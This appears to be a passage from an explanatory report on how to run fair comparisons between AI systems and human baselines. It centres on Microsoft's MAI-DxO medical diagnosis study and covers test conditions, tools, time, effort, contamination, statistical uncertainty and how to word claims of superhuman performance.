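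When a task has a correct answer, researchers can count mistaken corrections directly, which weakens the objection that good collaboration is subjective. Others might object that this work belongs to the existing field of human-computer interaction. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the field's usual methods, such as questionnaires and trained observers, are too slow for public rankings with hundreds of entries.

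The economic argument is harder to assess because it assumes that changing the tests would change what companies build, and companies also respond to customers, some of whom want to replace staff. Even if the argument is right, it is a reason to build different machines, not evidence about how good existing ones are. Anyone judging a claim that a system is superhuman still needs the comparison with people alone, even if a team test is available. If participants learned to accept every answer from a very accurate machine, the team's score would equal the machine's, and the test would cost much more to run.

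## Running a fair test and checking that the gap is real

A comparison with the right group of people can still mislead if the people and the machine took the test under different conditions. Chance can also produce a gap that would disappear with other people or other questions. Medical diagnosis is a good case for studying both problems. In 2025, Microsoft tested physicians without most of their usual tools, critics objected, and a later version of the test allowed some of them.

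### Microsoft's test of 21 physicians

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation built from 304 case records in the New England Journal of Medicine, which selects such cases because they are difficult and instructive. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever and failing lungs. The physician or AI system then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis.

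A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full record and answers the questions. If the record doesn't contain the result of a test, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible one, because in early trials the reply "not available" was a hint that the test was irrelevant. Another language model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5, where 4 or 5 counts as correct.

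Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play five doctors with different roles, such as proposing diagnoses or vetoing expensive tests. Running on OpenAI's o3, it got between 79.9% and 85.5% of cases right in its main settings, compared with 78.6% for o3 alone.

The human baseline came from 21 physicians in the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The physicians averaged 19.9% accuracy, and the best scored 41%. Microsoft AI's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, described its system's accuracy as "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians".

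### The same questions, instructions and scoring

The AI and the humans should answer the same questions, since an easier set favors whoever gets it. A tester can check for this by recalculating the gap on only the questions both answered. Microsoft's headline AI scores cover all 304 cases, but the physicians saw only the 56 most recent. This difference doesn't seem to have inflated the AI's lead, because AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. Each physician also completed only about 36 of the 56, in random order, which makes individual scores less certain but doesn't favor either side.

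Unequal instructions usually favor the AI system, because developers may spend weeks refining its prompt but only an hour on the instructions for people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people any worked examples that the AI system gets. One sign of unclear instructions is a wrong answer that would be right for a different question, such as naming a city when the question asks for a country.

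In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such details can change a human baseline. They took 960 questions about images from ten existing tests and gave them to 153 people under several conditions. When people saw an image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0%. Of 20 AI models, 13 scored higher than people in the first condition, but only six scored higher than people in the second.

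Most of those models receive the image and the question together, so the second condition is the fairer comparison. But readers often can't tell which condition a published baseline used. Kang and colleagues examined 101 papers that introduced tests of this kind. Fifty-two had no human baseline, 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested, and only one mentioned a time limit.

The answer format matters as well. Kang and colleagues had cut every question to two options, then gave another group 192 of the questions with their original two to five options. Accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points, and guessing explains most of the drop. In the easiest condition, people scored 73.6% with two options, which is what they would get by knowing 47% of the answers and guessing the rest:

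0.47 + 0.53/2 = 0.735

With four options, the same knowledge would give a score of 0.47 + 0.53/4, or about 60%. The actual score with the original options was 57.8%. A tester who gave people two options and the machine four would therefore make the people look much better than they were.

When answers are in free text, the marker can favor one side. Microsoft's Judge was o3, the same model that MAI-DxO ran on, so it might have given higher marks to answers that resembled its own. To check, physicians at the company marked 56 of the AI's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones. They disagreed with the Judge on five of the 112, too few to explain a gap of 60 points, and in four of the five they thought it had been too strict.

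### Time

Extra time favors whoever gets it, as when the examiners in the 2018 face study had three months and the students had one session. Even when the time limit is equal, its length can decide who wins, because people and machines don't improve at the same rate as they get more time. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on AI research tasks in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the people scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are now out of date, but the reversal is a good reason to report scores at more than one time limit, including the time the job normally allows.

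Unfinished answers or falling accuracy toward the end of a test can be signs that the time limit is too short for people. Microsoft set no limit, but it asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible during the study. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The request may have lowered their scores by encouraging them to hurry. Physicians who ordered more expensive tests tended to be more accurate, which weakly suggests that thoroughness helped.

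MAI-DxO did not outperform the physicians by spending more on tests, though. Its cheapest setting with about 80% accuracy cost $2,396 per case, compared with an estimated $2,963 for the physicians. Matching budgets this way, as TasteVal did with computing, can be more informative than matching hours when a machine works much faster than a person.

### Tools

Taking away a tool that people normally use favors the AI system. This has probably happened if people do much better at work than on the test, or if giving the tool back to a few of them raises their scores sharply. One of the tests in *HumanVQA* asks about small details in large images. Its published human accuracy is 98.95%, but people in *HumanVQA* scored only 60.6%, even with unlimited time and two answer options. Kang and colleagues suggest that some details were too small to see on a fixed-size screen, and recommend letting people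 zoom in.

Microsoft told its physicians not to use search engines, language models or other outside resources. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that textbooks and colleagues are essential to modern medicine. They also argued that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions about human diagnosis, and that the cases were unlike ordinary practice.

Nori and colleagues anticipated the objection about tools. The published cases are online, so a physician with a search engine might have found the answer. Search engines also display AI-written summaries, so the human scores would partly have reflected help from AI. They acknowledged that physicians normally use such resources and refer hard cases to specialists, and described their human scores as a first approximation. They argued that no single doctor could master such a wide range of cases, and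 asked whether AI should be compared with a hospital team instead.

This defense justifies banning open web search, but not removing everything else. A textbook doesn't contain the answer to a particular patient's case. Microsoft could have supplied an offline medical library or had physicians work in pairs.

A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, tested how much the tools mattered. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the complex cases correctly, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials got 36%, according to WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). Physicians without the tools, which included textbooks and internet search, got 22%, according to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026).

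The tools therefore narrowed the gap from 61 points to 47, assuming the physicians with and without them were equally good. Leaked answers can't explain the remaining gap, because any physician who found a published case online would have scored higher. Carvalho and colleagues were right that the 2025 test exaggerated the AI's lead, but most of that lead remained. The headlines changed accordingly, and *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) described the system as "more than twice as accurate as general physicians".

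The new test still left out specialists. 박 cites TechCrunch, a technology news site, which objected that hospitals would send cases this difficult to specialists or teams. A hospital that already does this can't tell from the 36% whether MAI-DxO would improve on its current results.

AI also outscored physicians in all eight recent studies of diagnosis and treatment decisions listed in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026). In one, by Liévin and colleagues, the task included using clinical guidelines and drug reference lists. The AI's plans for a first visit were appropriate 95% of the time, compared with 72% for 21 primary care physicians. But in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), the physicians again had no resources except the conversation with a simulated patient.

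### Equal conditions or normal ones

A test with equal conditions gives the AI system and the people the same information, tools and time, and supports the claim that the system has more ability at the task than these people when resources are equal. A claim about results, that using the system would produce better answers than the current arrangement, is supported by a test with normal conditions, where each side works as it would in practice.

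The two tests can have different winners. Suppose a program and a pharmacist each check the same 100 prescriptions, every one of which contains a dangerous drug combination. Without reference materials, the program finds 85 of the combinations and the pharmacist finds 60. With the interaction database that every pharmacy has, the pharmacist finds 95, while the program, which can't use the database, still finds 85. The program does better when neither has references, but a pharmacy would be less safe if it relied on the program instead of the pharmacist.

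A test can also unfairly favor the people. If the claim is about results, this happens when the tester switches off web search that the system's users would have.

Equal conditions can be hard to define. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of medical writing, so if physicians take the test without textbooks, the model still has what it absorbed from similar books. But physicians also spent years studying before the test. There is no neutral way to settle this, so a claim should come with a list of the tools each side had.

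The tools also affect which ability the test measures. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* gives the example of a test of historical knowledge. If the system can search the internet, its score shows how well it searches, not how much it remembers.

### Pay and practice

If the people taking the test make little effort, the AI looks better by comparison. A flat fee per question encourages them to rush, but a bonus for correct answers gives them a reason to be careful. Signs of low effort include answers given too quickly for the person to have read the question, and mistakes on very easy questions that the tester added as checks. Kang and colleagues used eight such checks. In their main online group of 100 people, 84 passed all eight and nobody failed more than two. They removed one person from another group for clicking through the questions.

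Excluding careless participants raises the human baseline, so the tester should set the exclusion rule before seeing any scores. The tester can check effort more directly by offering a bonus to a randomly chosen half of the participants. If that half averages 84% and the other half 80%, an AI system that scores 82% has beaten only the average of the people who had less reason to try.

Lack of practice also favors the machine when the test uses a format that people don't know. In two of the eight medical studies in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, physicians consulted with patients through an unfamiliar text chat. Microsoft's physicians also worked through a text chat, and nobody told them whether their diagnoses were right, so they had little chance to improve during the test.

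If people lack practice, their scores rise over the first few questions. The rise is easiest to detect when each person gets the questions in a different random order, as Microsoft's physicians did, because later questions are then no easier than earlier ones on average. The remedy is to give people practice questions, which don't count toward the result, until their scores stop rising.

### How the tester chose the questions

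Choosing questions that one side got wrong favors the other side, as some of the face identification tests showed. In medicine, much of the selection happens before researchers get involved. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) describes the New England Journal of Medicine's cases as highly curated and full of information, because they are meant to demonstrate ideal expert reasoning. A family doctor's daily experience with common illnesses is of limited use for such cases.

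None of the patients in Microsoft's 2025 test were healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. A system that readily flags rare diseases would do well on these cases and badly in a clinic. If one patient in 1,000 has a rare disease and the system wrongly flags 10% of the others, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real case.

A tester can look for this problem by repeating the comparison on ordinary cases. 박 reports that in the 2026 version of Microsoft's study, MAI-DxO got 80% on records from emergency department admissions and physicians got 47%. The gap was 33 points, compared with 47 points on the journal's cases when physicians had reference materials.

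The lead was smaller still in a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Some of its cases were real patients from the hospital's emergency department, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). At the first assessment of 76 of these patients, OpenAI's o1 model was right or nearly right in 67.1% of cases and physicians in 55.3%, a difference of nine patients. The two studies tested different AI systems and physicians, so the kind of case may not be the only reason for the smaller gap.

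### Whether the machine has seen the answers

If the test questions were in a system's training data, the system may have memorized the answers, which favors the machine. Memorization shows up when the system does much better on old questions than on new ones, or can answer without information it should need. Margondai and colleagues cite a study of a standard programming test in which models had to find the file that contained a bug, given only a description of the bug. The models succeeded far more often with software projects from the test than with other projects, which suggests that they had memorized parts of the test's projects.

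*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) checked for memorization in o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the journal's cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% of those from afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.59).

That is weak evidence that memorization didn't matter. The percentages imply 109 older cases and 34 newer ones, so the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points. The model might have been as much as 23 points better, or 10 points worse, on cases it could have seen.

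Microsoft's check was more reassuring. Its researchers hid the 56 most recent cases from the team that developed MAI-DxO, and the journal had published most of them after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on these as on the older cases. Where possible, testers should use only questions that are unpublished or newer than the system's training data.

### Chance from people and chance from questions

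Suppose ten professionals average 80% on a test of 100 questions, with a standard deviation of 8 points among their scores, and an AI system scores 84%. Ten other professionals might have averaged more than 84%, and the system might have scored below 80% on 100 other questions. The 4-point gap therefore depends partly on which professionals and which questions happened to be chosen.

The simplest calculation treats the two scores as independent. A standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. For the average of ten people it is 8/√10, or 2.5 points. For the system's score it is √(0.84 × 0.16/100), or 3.7 points. Together they give

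√(2.5² + 3.7²) ≈ 4.5 points.

The gap is smaller than its standard error. The 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the gap, so with other people and questions of the same kind, the system could be anywhere from 5 points behind to 13 points ahead.

This calculation treats the people and the system as if they had taken different tests. In fact they answered the same questions, and an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. Matching by question makes use of this. Suppose the results were as follows:

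| Questions | Average share of professionals who were right | Questions the system got right |
|---|---|---|
| 60 easy | 100% | 60 |
| 30 medium | 60% | 22 |
| 10 hard | 20% | 2 |

For each question, the tester takes the system's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and subtracts the share of professionals who were right. The difference is 0 on every easy question. On a medium question it is +0.4 if the system was right and −0.6 if it was wrong, and on a hard question it is +0.8 or −0.2. These 100 differences average 0.04, which is the 4-point gap, and their standard deviation is 0.28. The standard error due to the choice of questions is therefore 0.28/√100 = 0.028, or 2.8 points.

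That figure is right only for a claim about these ten people. For a claim about professionals like them, the tester must also include the 2.5 points due to the choice of people, which brings the total to about 3.8, so the gap could still be due to chance. Using 1,000 questions would reduce the first figure to 0.9, but with only ten people the total would still be about 2.7. With 100 people as well, the total would be about 1.2, and a 4-point gap would be convincing.

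Resampling gives a similar answer without formulas. A computer draws ten people at random from the original ten, putting each one back before the next draw, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It draws 100 questions in the same way, then recalculates the gap using those people's answers and the system's answers to those questions. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the gaps gives the likely range. This also works when people answered different numbers of questions, as Microsoft's physicians did. The range will be a little too narrow because ten people can't show all the variation in a profession.

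Even a matched test may fail to confirm a small gap. Nori and colleagues used a matched method to compare o3 on its own with o3 inside MAI-DxO. o3 scored 3.3 percentage points higher inside MAI-DxO (81.9% against 78.6%), but the difference was not statistically significant, even with 304 cases.

A system may also give different answers to the same question, especially if the task has many steps. The tester should run it several times and report the average result, not the best one.

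An average also doesn't show what share of people the system beat. A score of 84% is half a standard deviation above the professionals' average, so it would beat about 69% of them if their scores follow a bell curve. If the system beat seven of the ten professionals tested, the 95% confidence interval for the share it would beat in the whole profession would run from 35% to 93%, because the sample is so small.

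### What beating everyone in the test proves

Suppose a share s of a group would do better than the system. If the tester draws n people from the group at random, the chance that none of them does better is (1 − s)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of s at which this chance falls to 5%:

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the system beats everyone in the test, the limits are:

| People in the test | Share of the group who might still do better |
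|---|---|
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 12 | up to 22% |
| 21 | up to 13% |
| 59 | up to 5% |
| 299 | up to 1% |

Claude got the maximum score in Mercor's test and beat all 12 accountants, but up to 22% of comparable accountants might still tie with it. A tester would need about 3,000 people to show that fewer than one person in 1,000 would outscore a system.

The formula assumes that the people are a random sample of the group in the claim and that they worked independently. Few human baselines use a random sample. If the best members of a profession are too busy to volunteer, the true share could be above the limit. The result also applies only to the same test under the same conditions, so it may not hold with different questions.

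On the other hand, the formula counts only wins and losses, so it gives the same limit whether the system beat the best person by one point or by 40. MAI-DxO scored about twice as high as the best of the 21 physicians, so the share of similar generalists who could beat it without any tools is probably far below 13%. Estimating how far below would require an assumption about how good the very best generalists are, which a sample of 21 can't show.

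### How to word the claim

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people were in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they had. Developers should also report any differences between the people's test and the AI's. A claim that a system is superhuman can include most of this in a few sentences if it follows a template:

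> On [task], [system] did better than [share] of [group], when [conditions for each side]. By [measure], the system scored [result] and the people scored [result]. [Uncertainty].

Fortune (2025) quotes Microsoft's claim that MAI-DxO shows reasoning abilities that, in many respects, "exceed those of any individual physician". The 2025 study supports a narrower claim:

| Part | What the study supports |
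|---|---|
| Task | Diagnosing difficult published cases in a text simulation |
| Group | Generalist physicians in the US and UK |
| Share beaten | All 21 in the test |
| Conditions | The same simulated patients and no time limit, but no outside resources for the physicians |
| Measure | Share of diagnoses that the Judge marked as correct |
| Uncertainty | At most 13% of similar generalists would do better, if the 21 were a random sample |

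Written out, the claim becomes:

> On difficult published cases in a text simulation, MAI-DxO, running on o3, diagnosed more accurately than any of the 21 US and UK generalist physicians we tested, who worked without search engines or other outside resources. It diagnosed at least 79.9% of 304 cases correctly. The physicians averaged 19.9% on the 56 most recent cases, and the best scored 41%. If these physicians were a random sample, up to 13% of such generalists might do better than the system under these conditions.

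The original wording covers every physician, including specialists who treat the disease in question every week, but no specialists took part. The October 2026 results would allow Microsoft to make a stronger claim about test conditions, because physicians averaged only 36% even with textbooks and internet search. The results would not support a claim that patients do better when their hospital uses the system. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that Microsoft has planned a hospital study.
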